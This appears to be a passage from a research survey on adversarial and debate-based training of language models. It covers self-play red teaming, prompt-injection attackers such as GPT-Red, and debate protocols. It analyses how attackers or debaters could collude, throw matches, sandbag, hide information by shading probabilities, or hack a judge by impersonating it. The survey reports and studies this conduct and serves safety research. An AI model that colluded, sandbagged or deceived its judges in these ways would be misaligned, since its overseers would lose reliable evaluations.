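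Liu and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium. In training, the defender gave harmless responses to its own attacker almost every time. Yet attacks from WildJailbreak, a public collection, still succeeded against the 7-billion-parameter model 48.9% of the time after training, down from 86.4% before.

### What the extra rewards change

The game is also not exactly zero-sum, because Self-RedTeam adds rewards for following the required format and, for the attacker, for keeping the seed's intent. When both roles meet these requirements, the added rewards sum to a constant, so a softer attack raises the defender's reward by exactly as much as it lowers the attacker's. Soft attacks would then not increase the shared model's total reward even if the developer pooled the two rewards, as in the self-collusion case in code training. Self-RedTeam instead credits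 each role with its own reward.

The reward for keeping the seed's intent can still discourage good attacks, because the judge decides whether the attacker has kept it. Let h, f and v be the weights on harm, refusal and intent. If the attacker turns a harmful seed into a prompt that the judge labels harmful and the defender refuses, the attacker earns −h − f + v. If it disguises the prompt so well that the judge labels it benign, and the defender gives a harmful answer, it earns h − f − v. The failed attack therefore earns more than the successful one whenever v is larger than h. The defender would benefit too, but the attacker would be gaming its reward rather than colluding, because its extra reward comes from the judge's label and doesn't depend on what the defender does.

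Liu and colleagues argue that the extra rewards act as constraints on what each side may do, so the game within those constraints is still zero-sum and the theorem applies "verbatim". But the proof needs a small repair. It relies on an attacker that always sends X and a defender that refuses everything, and the constraints forbid both. The attacker must still be able to write benign prompts, and the defender must not refuse them.

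The argument holds again if the attacker sends X for every harmful seed and the defender refuses only the prompts that the judge labels harmful. The repaired theorem doesn't cover disguised prompts that the judge labels benign. It also describes training only approximately, because training replaces the constraints with fixed-size penalties.

### Does a moving defender keep attacks varied?

For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender. When GPT-4o sorted the attacks into 35 known tactics, 86.3% used the same one. No tactic accounted for more than 30% of Self-RedTeam's attacks. The effective number of tactics, which gives little weight to rare ones, was 4.6 with self-play and 1.9 without it. The attacker with a fixed defender also changed the seed's intent more often, and late in training only about 60% of its rewrites preserved it.

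A moving defender was not enough by itself, since self-play without private reasoning produced the least varied attacks of all.

The variety seems to have helped the defender. The table gives results for a 14-billion-parameter model. Training for both trained versions also included ordinary helpful answers, to preserve their conversational ability.

| Measure | Before training | Trained on fixed attacks | Self-play |
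|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| WildGuardTest attacks that succeed | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| "Do Anything Now" attacks that succeed | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Suspicious-looking benign prompts answered | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |

Self-play clearly improved protection against two of the three sets of attacks but not against the third, a family of role-play prompts that circulated online. It also made the model slightly more likely to refuse benign requests. Attackers that adapt to the defender remained dangerous. One that plans over several turns achieved 66% of its goals against the 14-billion-parameter model, down from 76% before training.

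### GPT-Red

In July 2026 OpenAI described a much larger effort in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026). The company trained an attacker, GPT-Red, with about as much computing power as it uses for the reinforcement learning of its main models. GPT-Red specialises in *prompt injection*, which uses text to make a model disobey its developer or user. The text can be in a chat message (direct injection) or in material that the model reads while it works, such as a web page or an email (indirect injection).

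Each round of training has six steps:

1. The system picks a task, a defender, a goal for the attack and the place where the attack will appear.
2. GPT-Red tries out attacks on the defender and submits one.
3. Programs and language models check that the attack obeys the rules, for example on length and format. An invalid attack earns 0.
4. The system inserts the attack, and the defender carries on with its task.
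5. GPT-Red earns reward if the attack achieves its goal, and the defender earns reward for resisting it and finishing the task.
6. Both models learn from their rewards.

These rewards are often not zero-sum. Suppose success is worth 1 to each side. A successful attack gives GPT-Red 1 and the defender 0. An attack that fails and leaves the defender able to complete its task gives GPT-Red 0 and the defender 1. An attack that fails but prevents the defender from completing its task gives both 0. Two models that pooled their rewards would therefore avoid disrupting the task, but they would gain nothing by replacing a successful attack with a harmless one.

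The third step is a validity gate, which is needed because some apparent successes reveal no weakness. In a separate set of exercises on harmful requests, the system rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden content and only ask the defender to rework it. Bullwinkel and colleagues had a related problem because their attacker often answered the harmful request itself instead of writing an attack. They gave such prompts a score of zero.

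A gate can't catch everything. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers commonly exploited ambiguous instructions or grading rules, so that a reasonable response counted as a failure. The attacker then earns a reward it shouldn't, the defender is wrongly penalized, and the principal sees a weakness that doesn't exist. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (August 2026) described improved grading that removes ambiguity and makes the grader harder to exploit.

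### One defender or many

In early experiments with a single defender, GPT-Red's predecessors often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. That defender was learning too, so training against a defender that keeps learning doesn't reliably prevent mode collapse. Wallace and colleagues found that training against many defenders helped, especially when they were robust to different kinds of attack. A single universal trick then earns less reward, and the attacker does better by probing each defender for its own weaknesses.

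To demonstrate this, they trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders and then tried the attacks it found for each one on the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to each defender. The experiment had no matching run with a single defender, so it doesn't measure how much variety the extra defenders added.

The finished model was a strong attacker. OpenAI's shorter announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), compares it with human attackers, based on a 2025 competition in which people tried to hijack AI agents. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%. Part of the gap arises because GPT-Red could test drafts on the defender. GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, roughly matched the human attackers when it had to submit a single untested attack, and did much better when it could test drafts first. Wallace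 and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would never try.

### When the developer's attacker also sets the exam

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and then used GPT-Red to test it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in an exercise modelled on the 2025 competition, 3.77%, 3.32% and 2.94% of attempts succeeded against the three versions of the model. The largest version failed against direct injections about 0.05% of the time.

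These percentages are shares of attempts, so they can't be compared directly with the 84% above, which is a share of scenarios. If each attempt had an independent 3.77% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 54% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since some scenarios are harder than others and GPT-Red learns from its failures.

Collusion is an unlikely reason for the low rates. GPT-Red had finished training before it wrote attacks for GPT-5.6, so it was never rewarded for that model's results. A shared blind spot is a more serious worry. GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5, and any kind of attack it never tries will be missing from both the training and the evaluation. OpenAI's held-out tests address this to different degrees.

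| Test of GPT-5.6 | What was new to the model | Who wrote the attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks | The attacks | GPT-Red | Resisted between 50% and 89%, together with the next row |
| Unused datasets, and all agentic coding tasks | The tasks | OpenAI's automated attackers | See above |
| Exercise modelled on the competition | The scenarios | GPT-Red | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
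| Attacks from the competition itself | The attacks and their authors | People | No attack succeeded, after OpenAI corrected one grading error |

The first three tests show that GPT-5.6 did more than memorise its training attacks, but unlike the human attacks, they can't reveal what GPT-Red misses. People wrote the human attacks for earlier models and had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6, so a perfect score is little evidence of how the new model would fare against a determined human attacker.

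The tests of direct injection rely more on OpenAI's own attackers, which supplied five of the six benchmarks. The sixth, Tensor Trust, comes from an online game. The system card also covers known attacks on search and function-calling tools, against which the largest version of GPT-5.6 scored 0.910 out of 1. OpenAI plans to keep using human and third-party testers alongside GPT-Red, and TechRepublic notes that the results still need independent testing.

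### Separate weights and blanket refusal

Self-RedTeam trains one model as both attacker and defender, while MAGIC and the system built by Bullwinkel and colleagues train a separate model for each role. Wen and colleagues argue that when the two roles share weights, their opposing goals pull those weights in conflicting directions. On WildGuardTest, attacks succeeded against a 7-billion-parameter model 36.5% of the time before training, 25.5% after Self-RedTeam and 2.3% after MAGIC.

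This comparison favors MAGIC, because Qwen3Guard judged the test and had also supplied MAGIC's training rewards. The corresponding figures were 25.6%, 19.4% and 13.4% with GPT-4o as the judge and plain harmful requests from a different benchmark. MAGIC's attacker also had an initial advantage from worked examples of 20 rewriting strategies, and none of these comparisons changes only the weights.

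Results from Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that other design choices matter as much. Their table includes AdvGame, a 2025 system that also trains two separate models.

| Defender (7 billion parameters) | Weights | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | Benign XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 85.9% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | Shared | 41.1% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | Separate | 8.5% | 81.2% |
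| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Separate | 31.7% | 95.6% |

Both systems with separate weights resisted attacks better than Self-RedTeam, but AdvGame refused benign requests about as often as Self-RedTeam did, so separate weights don't prevent unnecessary refusals. But they do let the developer release the defender without releasing a trained attacker, which OpenAI gives as a reason for keeping GPT-Red apart from its public models.

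Bullwinkel and colleagues mix in benign requests that don't involve the attacker and reward the defender for answering them helpfully, which discourages blanket refusal. On harmful requests, the attacker earns a score A for the harm it elicits and the defender earns 1 − A. The two scores always add up to 1, so deliberately weak attacks can't raise the total. The attacker also earns a reward for well-written prompts, regardless of what the defender does.

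MAGIC rewards refusals based on whether the original seed was harmful, whereas Self-RedTeam uses the rewritten prompt. MAGIC's attacker can therefore reduce its penalty by turning a harmful seed into an innocent question. If the defender answers the question, the defender loses 0.5 for failing to refuse, and the attacker gets −0.5 instead of the −1.5 it would get for an attack that the defender refused. The attacker is instructed to stay on topic, but no reward enforces this.

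Wen and colleagues also tested what the trained attacker contributes. A defender trained only on plain harmful requests, with no attacker, answered 49.6% of suspicious-looking benign prompts, down from 99.2%. One trained against a fixed attacker answered 91.6%, and the full system, in which the attacker also learns, answered 96.8%. But WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against the full system 19.8% of the time, compared with 12.7% for the other two. Training the attacker mainly helped the defender tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, but it also made the defender somewhat less resistant to attack.

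### Why mode collapse is not collusion

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attacker settled on a few ways of framing its requests, even though the defender was also learning. They tried two ways to encourage the attacker to vary its wording. One helped slightly but was hard to tune. The other kept the wording varied, but the main strategy stayed the same. They suggest rewarding new strategies directly or training against a varied pool of defenders, as OpenAI did.

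An attacker that has collapsed into repeating a few attacks can look like a colluding one, because both leave most of the defender's weaknesses unexplored. But collapse benefits only the defender, which can earn its reward by learning to block those few attacks. The attacker's reward falls as soon as the defender catches up. The attacker repeats itself because those attacks worked earlier and its training gives it little reason to explore. Rewarding it for new strategies should therefore help, but this may not prevent collusion, because a colluding attacker could vary its strategies and still keep every attack harmless.

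An attacker may also be too weak to compete. When Bullwinkel and colleagues skipped the attacker's preliminary training, the defender quickly dominated, because blocking weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. The attacker then rarely succeeded, so it had little to learn from. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against the resulting defenders 32.1% of the time on average, compared with 21.8% when the attacker had the preliminary training, though the three runs varied widely.

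A falling success rate in training could thus mean that the defender has improved or that the attacker has become weak, narrow or lenient. Testing attackers from different stages of training against defenders from different stages can help show which. Wallace and colleagues ran this test and found that later attackers were better at breaking every version of the defender, with almost no exceptions. An attacker that had learned to be lenient towards its partner should have become worse at this, unless it could recognise which version it was facing.

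## Does debate stop the two debaters from cooperating?

In red teaming only the attacker looks for weaknesses, but in debate each model makes a case and looks for flaws in the other's. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to train models on questions too hard for people to check alone. The judge only has to recognise a flaw once a debater has pointed it out, but learns little if the debaters keep quiet about each other's flaws.

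### The rules of the game

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each gives an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements.
4. A judge reads the debate and picks the winner.
5. The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries to maximise its chance of winning.

Suppose Alice, the first debater, claims there are 26 prime numbers below 100, when there are 25. She has to split her claim in two, and says 15 of them are below 50 and 11 are above. Bob, the second debater, knows the second figure should be 10 and disputes it. Alice splits that half again, Bob again disputes the part with the error, and after about seven rounds they disagree about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to check that number.

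Irving and colleagues prove that a judge limited to quick checks can settle any problem in the class PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Without a debate, the same judge could settle only problems in NP, whose answers are quick to check once someone supplies the evidence.

For real debates, the method relies on lying being harder than refuting a lie, a claim that Irving and colleagues leave to experiment. In their small test, a program tried to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, it chose the honest debater's answer 88.9% of the time. The researchers decided in advance which debater would lie, so the test couldn't show whether two debaters would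 choose to lie together.

### What the zero-sum reward rules out

If the debaters care only about winning, they can't both gain by going easy on each other, as in the test-writing game without an outside benefit. This is also why playing many debates in a row doesn't change the best strategy, as Irving and colleagues note.

The rules do allow both debaters to give the same false answer. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and the judge accepts any answer that both debaters give, then picks a winner at random. Each debater also receives an outside benefit, b, when the judge accepts the false answer. If both lie, each earns b on average. If one switches to the truth and wins the argument with probability r, it earns r + (1 − r)(−1 + b). The shared lie is therefore stable if

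b ≥ 2 − 1/r.

When b is zero, this requires r to be at most one half, so the judge must find the lie at least as convincing as the truth. That is a failure of judgment that needs no cooperation between the debaters. With a better judge, the debaters need a larger benefit, about 0.33 when r is 0.6 and 0.89 when r is 0.9. Even at r = 1, a benefit of 1 is enough, which is half of what a lone generator needed in the test-writing game. Lying together takes a smaller benefit than losing on purpose because each debater still wins half the time.

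Irving and colleagues discuss two ways debate could stop being zero-sum. A capable debater might hack the software that runs the debate so that both sides win forever. A developer might also reward both debaters for acting honestly, hoping to make debate less combative. Since the developer has no independent definition of honesty, the debaters could then collude on lies that sound consistent.

Debaters could also become lenient without any incentive to cooperate. Irving and colleagues worry about a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and forget how to point out lies because they no longer meet any, so a debater that starts lying again wins. They say practising against opponents from earlier stages of training may help, but they do not guarantee it.

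### Flaws that neither debater can find

In the debate about primes, Bob can always work out which half is wrong. But an *obfuscated argument* has a flaw that neither debater has the computing power to find. Suppose Alice argues that a program is correct because each of its 100 functions works. Bob has seen the program fail, so he knows that one function has a bug, but he can't tell which. If he has to dispute one, he has a 1% chance of picking the right one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that such arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments.

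Bob gets nothing in return for losing to an obfuscated argument, so his loss isn't collusion. But the judge would see the same thing if he had lost on purpose: an objection to a sound step, followed by a convincing defence.

Prover-estimator debate changes what Bob has to do:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
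3. Alice picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues on that subclaim in the same way, until it reaches something a person can judge.

Bob no longer has to locate the bug. He can give each function a 99% chance of working, which is the right figure given what he and Alice know. Alice doesn't know where the bug is either, so she can't say which figure is wrong, and Bob wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average, using a comparable amount of computation.

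Honest provers are at a disadvantage. Even if the program had no bug, Bob could give each function a 99% chance of working, and Alice could only reply that each figure should be 100%. A human judge would find it hard to settle such a small difference, yet the argument depends on it, because 100 independent functions that each have a 99% chance of working have only a 37% chance of all working.

Alice therefore needs a *stable* argument, whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities of the subclaims shift slightly. She could, for example, supply overlapping tests that would together be convincing even if a few were misleading. To defeat that argument, Bob would have to give low probabilities to many true subclaims, and Alice could dispute any of them. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, which makes it safe but useless for questions that have no stable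 argument. (The original 2025 proof defined stability wrongly, and the 2026 version corrects it.)

The guarantee also holds only on average across questions, so individual false claims may get through. And it describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, so he has to relearn it whenever she changes hers.

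### A protocol in which honesty is always the best strategy

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) removed both weaknesses for the same class of problems. Alice again breaks her claim into subclaims, but she also says which of them are true. Bob can either choose a subclaim to debate further or show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses.

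Suppose Alice claims that a statistical assumption is justified because most published papers on the subject correctly support it, and she lists two-thirds of them as doing so. If her claim about most papers is false, at most half correctly support the assumption, so she is wrong about at least one-sixth of all the papers, which is at least a quarter of those she listed. Bob can pick one of the listed papers at random and have at least a one-in-four chance of catching her.

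If Alice instead says that 50 of 99 papers support her, a single error would overturn the majority, so Bob might have to check all 50. He can object that the argument is too sensitive.

Li and colleagues measure sensitivity by a number ρ, which is 4 in the first example. Bob's chance of catching a lie is at least 1/ρ at each level, or 1/ρᵈ in a debate with d levels. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is at least 1 in 64, and about 293 independent attempts would give him a 99% chance of success. With 99 papers at each level, checking every branch would take 970,299 checks. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgment as a black box, using only the answers people give and not how they reach them.

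Honesty is now a *dominant strategy*, meaning it is a debater's best choice whatever its opponent does. The guarantee also holds for each individual question.

### Throwing the match

If honesty is a dominant strategy, an honest debater is protected whatever its opponent does. But honesty is dominant only when the debater has nothing to gain except by winning, so the judge is still exposed to a debater that would rather lose.

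Suppose Bob receives an outside benefit, b, when the judge accepts Alice's false claim. If he tries to win, he succeeds with probability w and earns w + (1 − w)(−1 + b) on average. If he loses on purpose, he earns −1 + b, which is higher only when b > 2. The lone generator in the test-writing game has the same threshold, and it doesn't depend on how good the protocol is at catching lies. When b is smaller but above zero, repeated play, side payments or reasoning about copies could still make cooperation worthwhile, as in that game.

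The protocol does matter if looking for flaws lowers Bob's reward, for instance because the developer penalises long answers. If a search lowers his reward by c, the threshold falls to 2 − c/w. If c is 0.1 and Bob has a one-in-four chance of catching the lie, a benefit of 1.6 is enough to make him lenient. If his chance is 1 in 64, a single search would lower his expected reward even when b is zero, so he would be lenient without gaining anything from Alice's success.

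Losing on purpose is easy to disguise, because it looks like an ordinary loss to the judge. In the debate about primes, Bob could dispute the half that Alice counted correctly. In the debate about published papers, he could pick a paper that he knows supports her. An estimator could give a false subclaim a high probability, and Alice would have no reason to dispute it.

The protocol of Li and colleagues suggests a partial remedy. Alice's answers and the agreed rule for combining them determine the probabilities with which Bob should pick subclaims, so in principle a program could make the random choice for him. Bob then couldn't steer the debate away from the flaw, but the principal would lose the benefit of anything he knows about where the flaw is, and people might have to judge hundreds of final claims.

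### A safety case that depends on opposed debaters

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The company would use debate to train the agent to be honest, and would continue the training while the agent is in use. The argument has four main claims, and collusion could undermine each of them.

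| Claim | What it relies on | How collusion could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the debaters to play well | Neither debater is neglecting a strategy that would earn much more reward | Both withhold their best objections |
| Good players are mostly correct | Winning requires correct answers, and a model that imitates human judges is accurate | The debaters share an outside benefit, or the judge model helps them |
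| The error rate stays low in use | Debate keeps correcting the agent | A lenient opponent lets errors through, and training reinforces them |
| The remaining errors can't add up to serious harm | Separate runs of the agent don't coordinate | Copies make errors that support each other |

Buhl and colleagues themselves warn that the judge model might misrepresent human judgment "in collusion with the system we are training". They also warn that copies of the agent might coordinate between runs without communicating, even though the developer resets the data centre each time. As part of their argument, they also have to show that the agent doesn't covertly coordinate with a second copy that answers researchers' questions.

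The first claim bears most directly on the two debaters. Buhl and colleagues call for *exploration guarantees*, evidence that the models aren't missing large rewards by leaving some strategies untried. Such a guarantee would expose a debater that deliberately loses debates, because that debater gives up wins it could have had. But Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to provide a robust guarantee, and they call this a major gap.

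One proposed test is to keep training Bob while Alice stays fixed. If Alice's reward doesn't fall much, she probably wasn't holding back. But the test is weak against collusion because Bob may be the same model as Alice and have the same reason to hold back. Another proposal, to estimate the missing reward by sampling many answers from a trusted model, doesn't rely on Bob's cooperation.

The safety case also includes a final check in which a version of the model debates each research paper n times, and the developer uses the paper only if every debate finds it true. If each debate independently missed a serious flaw 10% of the time, three debates would all miss it 0.1% of the time, but the figure would stay at 10% if the checkers were always lenient on the same flaws. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the overall argument isn't strong with current techniques.

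### Winning with true arguments that serve another aim

A debater may be able to pursue an outside benefit without winning less often, as the hidden objectives studied by Holland and colleagues show. Suppose two models debate whether a bridge design is safe, and one could win with any of several true arguments. If it always picks the ones that make a certain supplier look unreliable, the judge reaches the right verdict about the bridge but also forms an opinion of the supplier that nobody has examined.

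In the protocol that Holland and colleagues analyse, a debater reports a series of probabilities, and its opponent can challenge any of them. The judge upholds a challenge only if the probability is wrong by more than a set margin. Within that margin, the debater can shift its figures up or down to convey information about something else. Halving the size of these shifts reduces the information in each round to about a quarter, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

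This problem concerns one debater and the judge. The opponent wins as often as before, so it gains nothing from the shading. An honest opponent can't prevent the shading because no single figure is wrong enough to challenge.

Two debaters with a common aim could both shade their figures within the margin without lowering either one's chance of winning, so even a small shared benefit would be reason enough to do it. They could also exceed the margin, since the judge checks a figure only after a challenge, but a debater that didn't challenge the other's figure would give up a likely win. Under the definition of collusion given earlier, shading within the margin doesn't count as long as the debate remains equally informative about the question the principal asked. Exceeding the margin would count if it made the verdict less reliable.

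Holland and colleagues propose that the opponent also look for small deviations that persist over many rounds. This limits what a single dishonest debater can get away with, but the check fails if the opponent shares the debater's aim, unless the judge runs it instead.

### Debate without training

Most experiments test whether debate helps a judge, and many use models that weren't trained to debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed an answer, and a critic of the same model type agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then judged the answer. The table compares this with a version in which the proposer argued for its answer without a critic. The score averages the judge's accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones.

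| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change with debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Visual puzzles | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Visual puzzles | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

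Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's statements for itself. In the last two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less when a critic was present. Further rounds of argument did not measurably help, so most of the benefit came from one independent critique. In June 2026, the same researchers added mathematics problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?* and again found gains when the judge was capable enough.

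Elasky and colleagues didn't look for collusion, and their debaters had no training reward to gain from it. But using this format in training would be risky, because the critic can agree with the proposer and both can win. If each earned reward when the judge accepted an answer they had both endorsed, both would benefit whenever that answer was false and the judge accepted it.

Debaters may also converge because of their earlier training, without any reward for doing so. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, assigned two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 opposite sides on scientific and technical questions. They required each copy to stick to a consistent line of reasoning, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same position and express it in different words. That would make the debate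 less informative.

With that requirement in place, debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single model arguing for one answer did not help. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

### What training does to the critic

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that an earlier attempt to train debaters had not significantly improved judges' accuracy, and that the paper's own debaters were the first to do so. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, August 2026) describes a much larger experiment, in which one model was trained both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. A weaker model, which didn't change during training,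 judged each exchange eight times. The solver's reward was r, the share of these votes it received, and the critic's was 1 − r.

These rewards always add up to 1, so apart from penalties for format and length, the self-collusion that Code-A1 aimed to prevent would not raise the debaters' combined reward.

Without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or the absent critic, at first occasionally and eventually in almost every solution. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training with a real answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training with an answer key. The difference in peak accuracy is small, but Kenton and colleagues think it matters more that accuracy with a critic didn't fall afterwards,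 since a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

The critic's behaviour is the best available evidence on whether opposed rewards stop copies of a model from cooperating. Its usual prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often conceded. By late training it rarely did, whether or not the prompt asked for honesty. The reward removed a cooperative habit but also taught the critic to quibble with correct solutions. When Kenton and colleagues didn't limit the length of critiques, the critic won almost every debate by swaying the judge with long critiques. They think debaters will exploit the judge in ways like this by default unless developers restrict them.

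The critic stopped improving after roughly a quarter of the training. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded it directly for telling right solutions from wrong ones, and it learned to do so reasonably well. A critic that can spot wrong solutions but doesn't use that ability in debate could be lenient towards the solver. But when they rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the truth, it still improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge was too hard to persuade or its votes too noisy, which would explain the plateau without any leniency.

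They did not test for collusion, but one experiment came close. They told the solver to give a wrong answer and hide the mistake, and told the critic to lead the judge to the wrong verdict. So when the solver's answer was wrong, both were instructed to get the judge to accept it, but the critic was still rewarded for defeating the solver. At first the critic often missed blatant errors or conceded to faulty mathematics. After training, the solver ignored its instruction and solved the problems properly. Its peak accuracy roughly matched that of debaters with ordinary prompts. The critic kept inventing errors, which made the judge less reliable.

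Opposed rewards therefore overcame a shared instruction to mislead the judge, at least for the solver. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test because the aim came from a prompt rather than earlier training. The debaters also received nothing when the judge accepted a false answer, so b was zero throughout. Brown, Kirch and colleagues have since tried to build debaters that persistently sandbag on chosen topics, which is closer to the behaviour a colluding critic would need.

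Prover-estimator debate has had less testing. In *When Debate Fails*, subtitled as a study of "incentive misalignment", Guan and Hou present what they call its first end-to-end implementation with reinforcement learning. Researchers have directly tested deliberate collusion only in a different kind of debate, where several agents without opposed rewards discuss a question and settle on one answer. In *MADBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told three of five agents to push the same wrong answer, and the group then failed 28.3% of the tasks that it had otherwise answered correctly.

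## Do models favour their own family when they write tests or grade answers?

Opposed rewards can discourage two models from going easy on each other, but they can't make the models less similar. Similarity can weaken a test in three ways even when the models have no incentive to collude, and a developer who uses one model family for every role risks all three. A generator may write tests that suit models like itself. A judge may prefer answers that resemble its own. A generator and a target may also miss the same flaws, which is the shared blind spot from the median example.

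### How many flaws get through

Suppose that a coder misses 20% of the flaws that can arise in a program, and that a tester also misses 20% of them. If their misses are independent, 4% of flaws get past both. If they miss exactly the same flaws, 20% get through and the tester contributes nothing. In between, the share depends on ρ, the correlation between their misses:

0.04 + 0.16ρ.

At a correlation of 0.5, 12% of flaws get through, three times as many as with independent misses. The tester misses 20% of flaws in every case, so a developer who measured the tester alone on a standard set of bugs would not notice the difference.

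### Tests that suit their author

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write translation tests. Each model wrote 200 passages in each of four languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara, and all three models translated the passages into English. In one version, a separate scoring program graded the translations, and in another, the model that wrote the test did.

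The researchers define *self-bias* as a model's average rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other two models' tests. First place is rank 1, so a negative number means the model ranks higher on its own test.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes the test, separate program grades | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Model writes the test and grades it | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

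When the models both wrote the tests and graded the answers, each ranked itself first. GPT-4.1 had most of its advantage even when the separate program did the grading, while most of Claude's appeared only when Claude graded.

The passages help explain the advantage. Each model's passages resembled one another more than they resembled other models' passages, even on different topics. About 22% of Gemini's passages were heavily repetitive, and models translated their own repetitive text better than other models did. The models also wrote easier passages when they had to provide a translation at the same time. This looks like the soft testing in earlier sections, but the models received no reward for it.

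Variety reduced the bias. Between the 50 least varied and the 50 most varied of each model's 200 passages, self-bias went from −0.24 to −0.17 for Gemini, from −0.30 to −0.20 for GPT-4.1, and from −0.21 to slightly positive for Claude. Xu and colleagues also found much less bias when the models wrote in English, and conclude that the bias comes from limited skill in a language. GPT-4.1 doesn't fit this explanation well, because its self-bias on open-ended questions was about the same in English (−0.21) as in Bemba (−0.22).

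In subjects with definite answers, the answer key matters more than the style of the questions. In *Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), seven models wrote benchmarks in mathematics and language understanding. Each model's relative score was its score divided by the average score of all seven. On average, this relative score was 0.103 higher on a model's own mathematics benchmarks than on a human-written one, and 0.058 higher on its own language benchmarks.

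To find the cause, the researchers changed one ingredient of the benchmark at a time. Using the model's own answer key for human-written questions raised its relative mathematics score by 0.092. Using its choice of questions raised the score by 0.025, and using its wording raised it by 0.021. These effects were measured separately, so they don't add up to the total. A model that gets a question wrong when it writes the key tends to make the same mistake when it takes the test, so its wrong answer matches the key and counts as correct. Checking answers against a known correct solution, as Code-A1 does, would remove this error but not the bias in the choice of questions.

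### Judges that prefer familiar answers

A judge that ranks its own answers highly may be right, because a strong model writes good answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) therefore compares how a model ranks its own medical answer with how outside judges rank the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did, including judges whose answers rarely came first. Revealing who had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding authorship offers little protection.

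A judge's favouritism toward its own model family can be too small to matter when comparing models. In *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, judges were somewhat less likely to call a response unacceptable when it came from their own family. This held across 7,489 decisions after adjusting for each judge's strictness and each model's quality, but it did not substantially change how the models compared.

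A judge can also favour another model trained on its answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained copies of a small model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the trained copies against each other.

The preference leakage score measures how much two teachers favour their own students. For each student, the score takes the win rate given by its own teacher, subtracts the average of the win rates given by both teachers, and divides the difference by that average. The final score is the mean of the two results, expressed as a percentage. A score of 23.6% would arise if the two students were evenly matched overall but each teacher picked its own student about 62% of the time.

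The researchers then varied how the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers. They used a 7-billion-parameter student and models from the GPT and Gemini families.

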